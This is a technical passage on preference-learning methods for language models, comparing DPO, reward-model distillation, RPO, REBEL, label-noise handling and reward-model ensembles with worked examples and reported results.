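The theorem also requires the teacher's rewards to be correct. If they are wrong, the same proof shows that the policy becomes optimal for the wrong rewards. If the teacher has learned the length bonus from the earlier example, it scores the better, shorter answer 0.8 below the longer one, and at β = 1 the policy gives the better answer 31% of the time. A small β magnifies such errors. Distillation therefore improves on DPO only where the teacher is more accurate than the labels it learned from.

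### What can serve as a teacher

In DPO the policy is its own reward model, so both have the same size. Distillation uses a separate reward model as the teacher, which can be much larger than the policy because it is only used during training. The same teacher can also be used to train policies of several sizes.

The policy's training pairs also don't need labels. A developer can collect prompts from the people who will use the model, sample two or more responses to each from the reference model, and score them with the teacher. This partly closes the gap in coverage. In the example above, adding one pair containing "it just is" would be enough to determine the optimal policy. Using these prompts can also reduce annotation shift in the prompts if the teacher's scores are reliable on them. The scores were not reliable when Chang and colleagues tried a more varied dataset.

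The teacher doesn't have to be a Bradley–Terry model either, since the proof uses only the differences between its scores. It could be a ranking model trained to score winners a fixed margin above losers, or a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. But the scale of such scores is arbitrary. Tripling the scores has the same effect as dividing β by three, so a developer who changes the teacher has to tune β again.

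### Costs compared with DPO and reinforcement learning

The usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). According to *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), PPO keeps four models in memory at once, each with billions of parameters. These are the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network, which predicts the reward to reduce noise in the updates.

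| | DPO | Distillation | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | None | Fit once, score each pair once | Fit once, score every new response |
| New responses during training | None | None | Throughout |
| Models in use while the policy trains | Policy and reference model | Policy and reference model | Policy, reference model, value network and reward model |

DPO and distillation can also drop the reference model during training by storing its log-probabilities in advance, as in the pseudocode.

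Scoring takes little computation because a reward model reads a whole response in one pass, while a policy generates it one token at a time. Scoring is also easy to spread over many machines. Most of the extra computation compared with DPO comes from training the reward model. In the summarisation experiments of Fisch and colleagues, each reward model processed 192,000 pairs during training (3,000 steps of 64) and each policy processed 160,000 (10,000 steps of 16). Both started from the same small version of Google's PaLM 2, so for a single run the reward model roughly doubled the training computation. But the reward model doesn't depend on β, so the same one can be used for all seven values of β they tried, and it then adds only about a sixth to the computation for training the policies.

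### IPO and value-based calibration

IPO sets the target for d to ½ on every pair, so it is distillation from a teacher that scores every labelled winner ½ above the loser. Fisch and colleagues describe the same special case with a teacher that gives the winner 1 and the loser 0, and doubling β makes the two versions agree.

IPO sets the same target difference for every labelled pair, and these targets can contradict each other. If y₁ beats y₂ and y₂ beats y₃, the target is ½ for each pair, which puts y₁ 1 above y₃. Adding a label that y₁ also beats y₃ should make it more certain that y₁ is the best, but the target for that pair is also ½. The three targets can't all be met, and the best compromise puts y₁ only 0.67 above y₃. Fisch and colleagues prove that this shrinkage gets worse with longer chains of responses. A reward model used as the teacher gives each response one score, so its differences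 always add up and an extra pair does not change the targets.

Value-based calibration adjusts the teacher's scale for each prompt. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, have the reference model write several responses to each prompt, score them, and train on every pair with the loss

(t/s(x) − d)²,

where s(x) is the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. The aim is to stop prompts with widely spread scores from dominating training. The optimal policy is then the usual one with β multiplied by s(x), so the pull towards the reference model is stronger on prompts where the scores vary more. Within each prompt, the loss gives extra weight to the pairs that the policy fits worst.

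When all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, the normalisation divides by a small standard deviation, which turns tiny differences that may be mostly error into large targets. With only two responses per prompt, the standard deviation is always half the difference, so the normalised difference is always 2 and the teacher's information about the strength of the preference is lost. The method therefore needs many responses per prompt. Mao and colleagues used a β of 0.05, at which a difference of one standard deviation changes the odds by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. They report that a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than DPO and other methods that use only the order of the responses, on both dialogue and summaries.

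### Reward-aware preference optimisation

NVIDIA's reward-aware preference optimisation, or RPO, usually replaces the squared error with a different measure of distance. It compares the teacher's probability that y₁ wins, σ(t), with the policy's, σ(d), through the KL divergence between them:

σ(t) log[σ(t)/σ(d)] + (1 − σ(t)) log[(1 − σ(t))/(1 − σ(d))].

This loss also reaches zero at d = t. Apart from a constant, it is the average DPO loss over many judges who each choose y₁ with probability σ(t), so the teacher's σ(t) in effect replaces the missing votes. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary DPO corresponds to an infinite t for every labelled winner, and cDPO to a constant t, which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2.

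The two distances differ in how they score pairs with a clear winner. Suppose the teacher's difference is 10 and the policy's is 5. Both imply near-certainty that y₁ wins, and the KL loss is only 0.006. If the teacher considers the pair a tie and the policy's difference is still 5, the KL loss is 1.8. The squared error is 25 in both cases, so it penalises the harmless disagreement as heavily as the serious one.

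NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the largest documented use of distillation in a released model. The developers first trained the model with DPO on 160,000 pairs and found that the probabilities of both responses fell, even when the preferred response was good. They also found that DPO made the model unlearn some rejected responses that were only slightly worse than the preferred ones. They then ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs, with NVIDIA's own reward model as the teacher. Each round used the previous round's policy as both its starting point and its reference model.

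| Benchmark | After DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, conversation | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 88.5% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| HumanEval, code | 67.1% | 70.7% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 61.7% | 78.2% | 79.9% | 79.9% |

The improvement is large, but the preference pairs changed along with the loss. RPO used nearly twice as many pairs as DPO, chosen with a looser quality filter, and started from a model already trained with DPO. The results show that distillation works at this scale, but not how much of the gain another round of DPO on the new pairs would have produced.

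Sun and colleagues later ran the controlled comparison and found that distillation did not outperform DPO. They used the Nemotron reward model as an oracle and started from two Llama 3 models they had fine-tuned on example responses. For each of 120,000 prompts, they sampled several responses and paired the one the oracle scored highest with another chosen at random. DPO received only the preference labels, while the distilled policies received the oracle's exact scores. The table gives win rates against the starting model on new prompts, as judged by the oracle.

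| Training method | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Distillation, KL loss | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Distillation, squared error | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| KL loss, fresh responses | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Squared error, fresh responses | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| KL loss, fresh responses, fitted reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Squared error, fresh responses, fitted reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

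With fixed pairs, the squared-error loss used by Fisch and colleagues trailed DPO by 7 to 10 points, even though the teacher was the true reward. The theorem's condition on the reward held exactly, so the shortfall must have another cause, such as the limited coverage of the pairs or training that ended before reaching the minimum. The weight that squared error puts on extreme scores may also contribute, since the KL loss nearly closed the gap.

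Distillation had little to correct in this experiment. The labels contained no errors, and Sun and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping point by the oracle's score on separate prompts, which guards against DPO's tendency to produce extreme policies. Win rates also don't account for how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so they favour a loss that moves it further.

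The last two rows show the risk of using a fitted reward model as the teacher. When Sun and colleagues fitted a reward model to the labels and used its scores to train the policy on fresh responses, the policy barely beat the starting model. The fitted model's scores kept rising while the oracle's fell, which is overoptimisation. DPO on the same labels did far better. Sun and colleagues did not try the fitted reward model on the fixed pairs, where the policy has less opportunity to find responses that the teacher overrates.

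### REBEL and training on fresh responses

REBEL, by Gao, Chang and colleagues, uses the squared distillation loss but collects new pairs as the policy changes. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the policy is trained to fit the difference in scores. The current policy also serves as the reference model for that round.

Replacing the reference model each round lets the policy drift. If each round fits the scores perfectly, it multiplies the probability of every response by exp(r/β) and rescales. In the example with a teacher score difference of 1.2 and β = 1, the better answer has a probability of 0.77 after one round and 0.97 after three, the same as after a single round with β = 1/3. The number of rounds therefore affects how closely the policy follows the teacher as much as β does.

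In return, REBEL has a guarantee with weaker conditions than Theorem 1. After T rounds, at least one of the policies trained so far has an expected reward that falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most about

√(1/T) + √(C·e),

up to constant factors. Here e is the average squared error of the regression on the sampled pairs, and C is the largest factor by which the comparison policy makes any response more probable than the sampling distribution does. The fit can thus be imperfect, and the samples need to cover only the responses that the comparison policy would give. For long responses C can still be enormous, so the bound is more useful for showing what training depends on than for predicting results.

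Gao, Chang and colleagues tested REBEL on Reddit summaries and used GPT-4 to compare each summary with one written by a person. DPO trained on the human preference labels. Iterative DPO collected fresh responses, as REBEL did, but kept only the order of the scores and trained with the DPO loss. The PPO result for the largest model comes from another paper.

| Method | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
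|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | not tested |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 78.1% |

The gap of 7 to 8 points between iterative DPO and REBEL comes from REBEL's use of the size of the score difference as well as its sign. At 2.8 billion parameters, DPO and REBEL scored almost the same on the reward model (2.40 and 2.44), but DPO's policy had moved more than twice as far from the reference model in KL divergence and won many fewer comparisons. REBEL needed about as much time and memory as iterative DPO and less of both than PPO. DPO needed the least of both.

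A second experiment is closer to the method of Fisch and colleagues. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model generated five responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, and an open reward model selected the best and the worst. The Llama model was then trained on the same pairs with either one round of REBEL or one pass of DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate was 48.3% for REBEL and 44.9% for DPO, but the uncorrected rates were almost equal, at 41.8% and 41.6%. Their Arena-Hard scores were also close, at 34.5% and 34.0%. Two more rounds of REBEL barely changed the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate but lowered the Arena-Hard score to 30.0%, which Gao, Chang and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

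Distillation is nearly the same as reinforcement learning when the responses are freshly sampled from the current policy. Sun and colleagues show that a gradient step on the squared loss is then the same as a step of REINFORCE leave-one-out, which compares each response's score, after the KL penalty, with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. NVIDIA used this method to train another released model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct.

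### Training on labels and scores together

Distillation discards the labels once the teacher has learned from them. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, keep both. Their method ML-RDPO adds the two losses. For a pair whose label favours y₁, the total is

−log σ(d) + (t − d)² / (2V),

where V is the variance of the errors in the score difference t. A developer who trusts the scores chooses a small V, which makes the method behave like distillation. With a large V it behaves like DPO.

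When the teacher's difference is t = 1.2 and V = 1, a label that agrees with the teacher puts the minimum of the total loss at d = 1.40, slightly above t. If the label is flipped, the minimum moves to d = 0.56, so the policy still prefers the better answer, but less strongly. A single label can shift the target by at most V, however long training lasts.

The other main method, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the teacher's difference t from the policy's difference d inside the DPO loss. The loss becomes small only once d exceeds t. Like the DPO loss, it has no minimum at a finite d for a single label. A third variant, RIPO, makes the same change to IPO, which amounts to distillation with ½ added to each target.

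Viano and colleagues prove that accurate scores let RDPO and ML-RDPO learn from far fewer pairs than DPO, whose known guarantees get exponentially worse as the range of rewards grows. This advantage shrinks as the scores get less accurate. They compared the methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO had the highest average win rate and ML-RDPO the second highest, ahead of DPO, IPO, RPO and distillation alone. RDPO's loss has no minimum on a single label. Qu and colleagues also found that such a method, rDPO, beat losses with finite minima.

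ML-RDPO's derivation assumes that, for a given pair, errors in the label are independent of errors in the score. This is plausible when people supply the labels and a reward model trained on other data supplies the scores. It is much less plausible when one AI judge supplies both, or when the reward model was trained on the same labels as the policy.

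## When a reward model is a better guide than its labels

A reward model contains no information about the judges' preferences that its training labels lack. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. The reward model's scores can still be closer to the true preferences than the individual labels are, just as the average of many rough measurements is usually more accurate than any one of them. This requires the label errors to be largely independent and the reward model to pool pairs that really are alike.

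### One hundred similar pairs

Suppose that 100 prompts each come with a clear answer and a muddled one. Every careful judge would prefer the clear answer, but 20 of the labels are wrong. Suppose also that the teacher cannot tell the pairs apart, so it has to give all of them the same difference d. With ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) as before, its total loss is

80 ℓ(d) + 20 ℓ(−d),

which is lowest at d = log(80/20) = log 4, or 1.39. The table gives the difference between the clear and the muddled answer for this teacher and for two policies.

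| | 80 correctly labelled pairs | 20 flipped pairs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with one difference for all pairs | 1.39 | 1.39 | 100 |
| Policy distilled from this teacher | 1.39 | 1.39 | 100 |
| DPO policy that fits each pair separately | rises without limit | falls without limit | 80 |

The flipped labels shrink the teacher's reward difference, so the distilled policy is less confident than it should be, but it still favours the clear answer on every prompt.

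Correct labels reliably outnumber flipped ones only if there are enough similar pairs. At a flip rate of 20%, the majority is wrong 20% of the time with one pair, 6% with five similar pairs and 2% with nine. Pooling can also override correct labels. If the 20 labels that disagreed with the majority were right, because those prompts needed a different kind of answer, this teacher would get all 20 wrong.

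The teacher's scores are also graded, so a good teacher gives two nearly tied responses almost the same score, and the policy has little to learn from the pair. Training on such scores would probably have prevented much of the damage that Razin and colleagues found in safety training, where most pairs consisted of two refusals.

Developers can check a teacher on held-out labels even if those are as noisy as the training labels. If labels are flipped at random at rate ε, a model that ranks a share A of the pairs correctly agrees with a share ε + (1 − 2ε)A of the labels. On a second set of labels for the same 100 pairs, the teacher would agree with 80% and the separately fitted DPO policy with 68%, so the better model still scores higher. This check suits reward models better than policies, because policies also have to write good responses.

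A reward model larger than the policy may be more accurate, but it can also memorise more flipped labels, so it still needs regularisation or early stopping.

### The two routes can have the same optimum

The teacher's advantage in this example comes from pooling labels across pairs, which a policy can also do. Im and Li proved that DPO averages out randomly flipped labels early in training if the data are plentiful and well separated. A teacher with a separate score for every response would learn the 20 flipped pairs backwards, as the DPO policy does in this example.

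Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this. Every policy has an implicit reward, so a set of possible policies corresponds to a set of possible rewards. If the reward model can represent exactly those rewards, then fitting it to the labels and finding the best policy for it gives the same policy as DPO, because both methods find the reward in that set that makes the labels most probable. The result holds for any number of pairs, however poorly they cover the possible responses, but it assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the policy can represent it.

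Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that the two routes also agree, both finding the true optimum, when labels are unlimited, the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the best distribution over responses.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* argues that the two methods are not equivalent when the reference model makes the worse response much more likely than the better one. Suppose it makes the worse response e⁵, or about 148, times as likely, the true reward difference is 1.2, and β = 0.5. The best policy under the KL-regularised objective multiplies the odds of the better response by e^2.4, or about 11, which leaves the worse response about 13 times as likely. With enough labels on the pair, the DPO loss is lowest at the same odds. The example therefore shows a defect in the objective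 that both methods share, which distilling from a perfect teacher would not remove.

### When the reward is easier to learn than the policy

The two routes perform differently when one of the models is too limited. Shi and colleagues work out which does better in each case, still assuming unlimited labels and exact optimisation. They use reinforcement learning for the two-stage route and judge both routes by the KL-regularised objective with the true reward.

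| | Policy can represent the optimum | Policy cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | Two-stage route at least as good |
| Reward model cannot | DPO at least as good | Either can do better |

A limited reward model loses information that DPO would have used. With a limited policy, reinforcement learning still finds the best policy available, while DPO finds the one whose implicit rewards best fit the labels, which may be a different policy. Distillation on fixed pairs doesn't automatically have this advantage over DPO. If the policy cannot match all the teacher's reward differences, distillation minimises the error on the training pairs, and the resulting policy may not be the one with the highest reward.

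Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model with a dataset of safety preferences, using a version of DPO that collects fresh responses. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. Reinforcement learning did better than DPO when the reward model was perfect and the policy was limited, but DPO did better whenever the reward model was limited, whether or not the policy was too. They also suggest that a weak reward model explains why DPO beat PPO in an early result of Rafailov and colleagues.

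Even when the reward model and the policy are both flexible enough, learning the reward may take fewer labels. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token before the later ones exist. The best probability for the first word of an answer depends on how the reference model would continue from it and how good those continuations would be, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

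The formal version of this argument uses a task with two-token responses. Each token has d features, and only k of them affect the reward for the first token. With n labelled pairs, a reward model restricted to k features can reach an average squared error of about k log d / n. When n is at least of order d², no method of fitting the DPO policy can do better than about d/n. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used 4.2 to 7.5% of its features. If 50 of 1,000 features mattered, k log d would be about 345, compared with 1,000 for d, so the reward model would need roughly a third as many labels, ignoring constants.

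That advantage is hard to obtain in practice, because finding the right k features means searching through a huge number of combinations. Shi and colleagues also analyse a faster method, with an error bound of about √(k log d / n). They prove the limit on DPO for n above d², and in that range the faster method's bound is worse than DPO's. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method. In their experiment with between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, however, ordinary explicit reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards as the number of pairs fell.

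Swamy and colleagues offer a related explanation for why two-stage training works. They argue that in many tasks checking an answer is easier than producing one, so fitting a reward model first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some fairly simple reward. In summarisation experiments, they compared this explanation with others, such as better regularisation and the benefits of fresh samples, and found the least evidence against it. If they are right, a teacher should help least on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing it.

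### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar data

Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO generalises to unfamiliar data as well as an explicit reward model does, though their first results suggested that it might. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, each on one of three preference datasets, both as an explicit reward model and with DPO. They measured how often each reward ranked the preferred response higher, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

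On familiar data, the explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the runs. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the runs, though by a small margin. The implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. Part of this gap may come from the training settings, since the explicit models were trained for one pass through the data and the DPO models for two.

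Lin and colleagues also tested two kinds of annotation shift separately, using a 2-billion-parameter model. In one, the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles. In the other, the prompts stayed the same but a different model wrote the responses. The explicit reward model did better in both.

They ran two rounds of iterative DPO, ranking the new responses with one reward or the other, to test whether the small difference affects the final policy. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

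| Reward used for ranking | Starting model | After ordinary DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| DPO's implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The explicit reward improved the win rate by 3.8 points over ordinary DPO, and the implicit reward by only 1.0. Both had learned from the same labels, so the larger gain came from how the explicit model generalised. These results support using a teacher under annotation shift, but they do not show whether it resists label noise, because Lin and colleagues did not add flipped labels to any dataset.

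### Better rankings do not guarantee better responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that ranking accuracy can be misleading. They relabelled four public datasets using an oracle, an 11-billion-parameter preference model that reads two responses together and predicts which is better. For offline training, they applied the IPO loss to these labels. For online training, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels, used it to compare new responses from the policy, and applied the IPO loss to the results. The smaller preference model and the policies each had 770 million parameters.

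Online training generally gave higher win rates than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. The fitted preference model also ranked 70 to 90% of its training pairs correctly, compared with about 70% at most for the offline policies. But ranking accuracy didn't explain the win rates. Accuracy and win rate had little correlation among the offline policies, and the online policies wrote better responses while ranking fewer than half of the original pairs correctly.

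To isolate the effect of fresh sampling, Tang and colleagues also saved all the responses from an online run with the preference model's labels, shuffled them, and used them for offline training. On most datasets, the resulting policies did little better than policies trained on the original labels. So using a fitted preference model was not enough, at least with this loss and a small policy. The gap between online and shuffled training narrowed on two of three tasks with policies of up to 11 billion parameters. It also largely disappeared with a loss that only makes the preferred response in each pair more likely.

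The shuffled data resemble distillation data because, in both, a fitted model judges a fixed set of pairs. However, the policies learned only from the model's choices, without the graded scores that distillation uses. The experiment therefore weakens the case for using a teacher on fixed pairs but does not settle it.

Response pairs generated by highly trained policies barely helped offline training, even with the oracle's own labels. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. For distillation, this suggests scoring responses sampled from the reference model, even if better ones are available elsewhere.

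### Memorised flips and iterative data smoothing

A reward model that trains for too long loses its advantage over the labels. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates this with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first two responses 1,000 times but the first and third only once. The third response wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the best-fitting reward for the third response is infinitely higher than for the first, and a policy with little KL penalty will always choose the third.

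Early stopping helps because frequent comparisons move the scores first. Zhu and colleagues show that if all scores start equal, one gradient step makes them proportional to each response's wins minus its losses. In a typical sample, the first response beats the second 731 times, loses to it 269 times, and loses once to the third. The totals are +461 for the first response, −462 for the second and +1 for the third, so the best response still ranks first. But after one step, the differences between the scores may be far from their true sizes, so Zhu and colleagues propose training for longer while gradually replacing the labels with the model's own predictions.

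Let y be 1 if the first response in a pair won and 0 if the second did, and let Δ be the reward model's score for the first response minus its score for the second. Iterative data smoothing then works as follows.

1. Train the reward model for one pass on the loss −y log σ(Δ) − (1 − y) log σ(−Δ).
2. Replace each y with (1 − λ)y + λσ(Δ), where λ sets how fast the labels change.
3. Repeat both steps with the new labels, returning to the best earlier version of the model if the loss on validation pairs has risen.

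In the example of 100 similar pairs, suppose the teacher has reached a difference of 1.39 in favour of the clear answer, so that σ(Δ) = 0.8. With λ = 0.7, the value used in the language-model experiments, a correct label changes from 1 to 0.86 and a flipped one from 0 to 0.56, which slightly favours the clear answer. The average over all 100 labels is still 0.8, so the teacher's best difference stays at 1.39, but memorising the 20 errors would now reduce its loss by much less.

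On a rare pair, the scores barely move at first, so σ(Δ) stays near 0.5. A label of 1 then becomes 0.65, 0.55 and 0.51 over three passes, leaving the pair nearly tied. This keeps the teacher's preferences weak where it has little evidence, but it also erases correct labels on unusual prompts.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the observed preference rates on frequent pairs if the labels change slowly enough. In the simplified equations they analyse, the only fixed point is a tie between the two responses, so the method's result still depends on when training stops. In their experiments, they changed the labels much faster than the proof allows.

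For those experiments, they used a 6-billion-parameter oracle to label a dataset of assistant dialogues, sampling each label from the oracle's Bradley–Terry probabilities. They fitted reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Under ordinary training, the loss on held-out pairs began to rise after one or two passes through the data, but with smoothing it kept falling. They then used the version of each reward model with the lowest validation loss to train a 125-million-parameter policy by reinforcement learning. With the ordinary reward models, the oracle's score for the policy began to fall within a few thousand steps, but with the smoothed ones it kept rising.

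Smoothing did better than early stopping alone in these runs, but the policy was very small and the noise was random, the kind that averaging handles best. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the preference data may also contribute to overoptimisation.

### Shared bias and unfamiliar responses

Pooling labels increases the error when most of them share the same bias. Suppose that 80 of the 100 labels favour the muddled answer because it is longer, and only 20 come from careful judges. The teacher then learns a difference of 1.39 in the wrong direction and ranks all 100 pairs incorrectly, whereas the labels got 20 right. Iterative data smoothing would pull those 20 labels towards the majority. Held-out pairs would not reveal the problem if their labels had the same bias, because a biased teacher would score best on them. Fisch and colleagues accept that distillation needs a reliable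 way of extracting a reward from noisy preferences, and averaging labels cannot provide one if most are wrong for the same reason.

A reward model trained on good labels can still fail on responses unlike those in its training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured this during reinforcement learning. They used a model of the reward model's training data to find responses containing at least one token that the data did not support in that context. They paired each of the policy's responses with one from the starting model and compared the reward model's ranking with the oracle's. The reward model ranked 75.91% of the pairs correctly when the responses contained only supported tokens, about the same as on its test set. Its accuracy on the other responses was 58.10%, not far above chance, and the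 policy produced more of them as training went on.

Distillation on fixed pairs largely avoids such errors during training if the pairs resemble the teacher's training data, but it does not fill the gaps in coverage described earlier.

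## Building and combining reward-model ensembles

A single reward model gives no sign that a response is unlike anything in its training data. It still returns a score, and the policy trains on it. Several reward models trained on the same labels can flag such responses, because they tend to agree on familiar responses and disagree on unfamiliar ones. An ensemble combines their scores, and some ways of combining them lower a response's score when the models disagree.

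### Equally accurate models that choose different responses

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much such models disagree. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes. Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The table shows their results on Reddit summaries. The last two columns give the share of prompts on which two reward models chose the same summary from 16 samples. Two models choosing at random would agree 6% of the time.

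| Parameters | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Same choice, shared pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The 25 models of each size are almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, so a developer cannot use that accuracy to decide which one to trust. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose different summaries more than half the time, and the larger models agreed less often than the smallest ones. Results were similar for assistant dialogues. Eisenstein and colleagues call reward models underspecified because many different reward functions rank the familiar pairs about equally well, and the random seeds determine which one training produces.

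Some of these different choices are harmless, because two of the 16 summaries may be almost equally good, but others matter. When a reward model with 3 billion parameters chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for random summaries. Other models with the same pretraining gave the chosen summaries 2.63 on average, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappears when an equally accurate model from another pretraining run does the scoring. During reinforcement learning against one reward model, the models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

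### How to make the members differ

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. The simplest way to get different members is to fine-tune the same pretrained model several times with different seeds, which change the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training pairs. But the members still share their pretraining, and the table shows that they agree much more often than models from separate pretraining runs. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported poor results with reward-model ensembles and suspected that the shared pretrained model was the reason.

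Separate pretraining runs give more varied ensemble members, but few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model five times. Reward models built on different public language models might substitute, though they would also differ in quality.

Members can also train on different data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses bootstrap resampling to train an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. Each member trains on pairs drawn at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed. If each sample is as large as the original dataset, it leaves out about 37% of the pairs. A given flipped label is then missing from the training data of about a third of the members, which have to score that pair by generalising from others. But each member also learns from fewer distinct pairs, so it may be less accurate.

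Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the number of parameters needed for an ensemble. An adapter is a set of small trainable matrices added to the layers of a frozen language model. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three designs for an ensemble of k members. Let M be the number of parameters in the language model, L the number in the output layer that gives the score, and A the number in an adapter.

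| Design | Parameters in total |
|---|---|
| Independent reward models | k(M + L) |
| Shared language model, separate output layers | M + kL |
| Shared language model, separate adapters and output layers | M + k(L + A) |

With three members built on a 7-billion-parameter model, the first design needs 21 billion parameters, while the others need little more than 7 billion. Members that have only separate output layers can't differ much, because they all use the same internal representation of the response. Adapters let each member change that representation slightly. But adapters alone worked poorly, because the underlying language model had never been trained to predict rewards. Zhang and colleagues therefore first trained the whole model on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters on another. Members built this way share their pretraining and part of their reward training.

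### Why the scores need a common zero

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so the zero point can differ between ensemble members and between prompts. These differences don't affect how responses to the same prompt compare on mean score, because shifting one member's scores changes the mean by the same amount for every response. They can change how responses compare on the minimum, the median and the standard deviation.

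Suppose model A scores the shorter answer about the sky 1.2 and the longer one 0, while model B scores them 4.5 and 5. The minimum is 1.2 for the shorter answer and 0 for the longer one, so B's opposite preference has no effect. Subtracting 5 from both of B's scores doesn't change its preferences, but the minimum becomes −0.5 for the shorter answer and 0 for the longer one, so the longer answer now scores higher.

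Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty to the reward model's loss on each pair:

η (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², with η = 0.01.

The penalty is zero when the two scores sum to zero, so it sets their zero point without changing the difference between them. In the example, A's scores become 0.6 and −0.6, and B's become −0.25 and 0.25. The minimum is −0.25 for the shorter answer and −0.6 for the longer one, so the shorter answer ranks higher, in line with A's stronger preference.

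Models that rate one response at a time, such as classifiers trained to detect factual errors, already have a fixed zero and don't need the penalty. Reward models from different developers may also use different scales, which a common zero doesn't correct.

### Rules for combining the scores

Let r₁, …, r_k be the scores that k reward models give to one response, with mean m and variance v = (1/k) Σ (r_i − m)². The main rules are:

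- the mean, m;
- the median;
- the minimum, also called worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, m − c·v, also called uncertainty-weighted optimisation;
- the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, m − c·√v, also called a lower confidence bound.

The last three are conservative because they lower the score when members disagree. Suppose five reward models score three answers to the question about the sky. One answer is plain, one is repetitive but the fifth model greatly overrates it, and one uses an unusual analogy.

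| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | m − 0.5v | m − √v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Repetitive | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Analogy | 3.0, 2.4, 0.6, 1.8, 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.68 | 1.20 |

Only the mean ranks the repetitive answer above the plain one, because of a single score of 5.0. But the minimum also ranks the analogy below the plain answer because of a single score of 0.6, even though four of the five models score the analogy clearly higher. The minimum has no constant to tune, but one model's low score can make it rank a good response too low.

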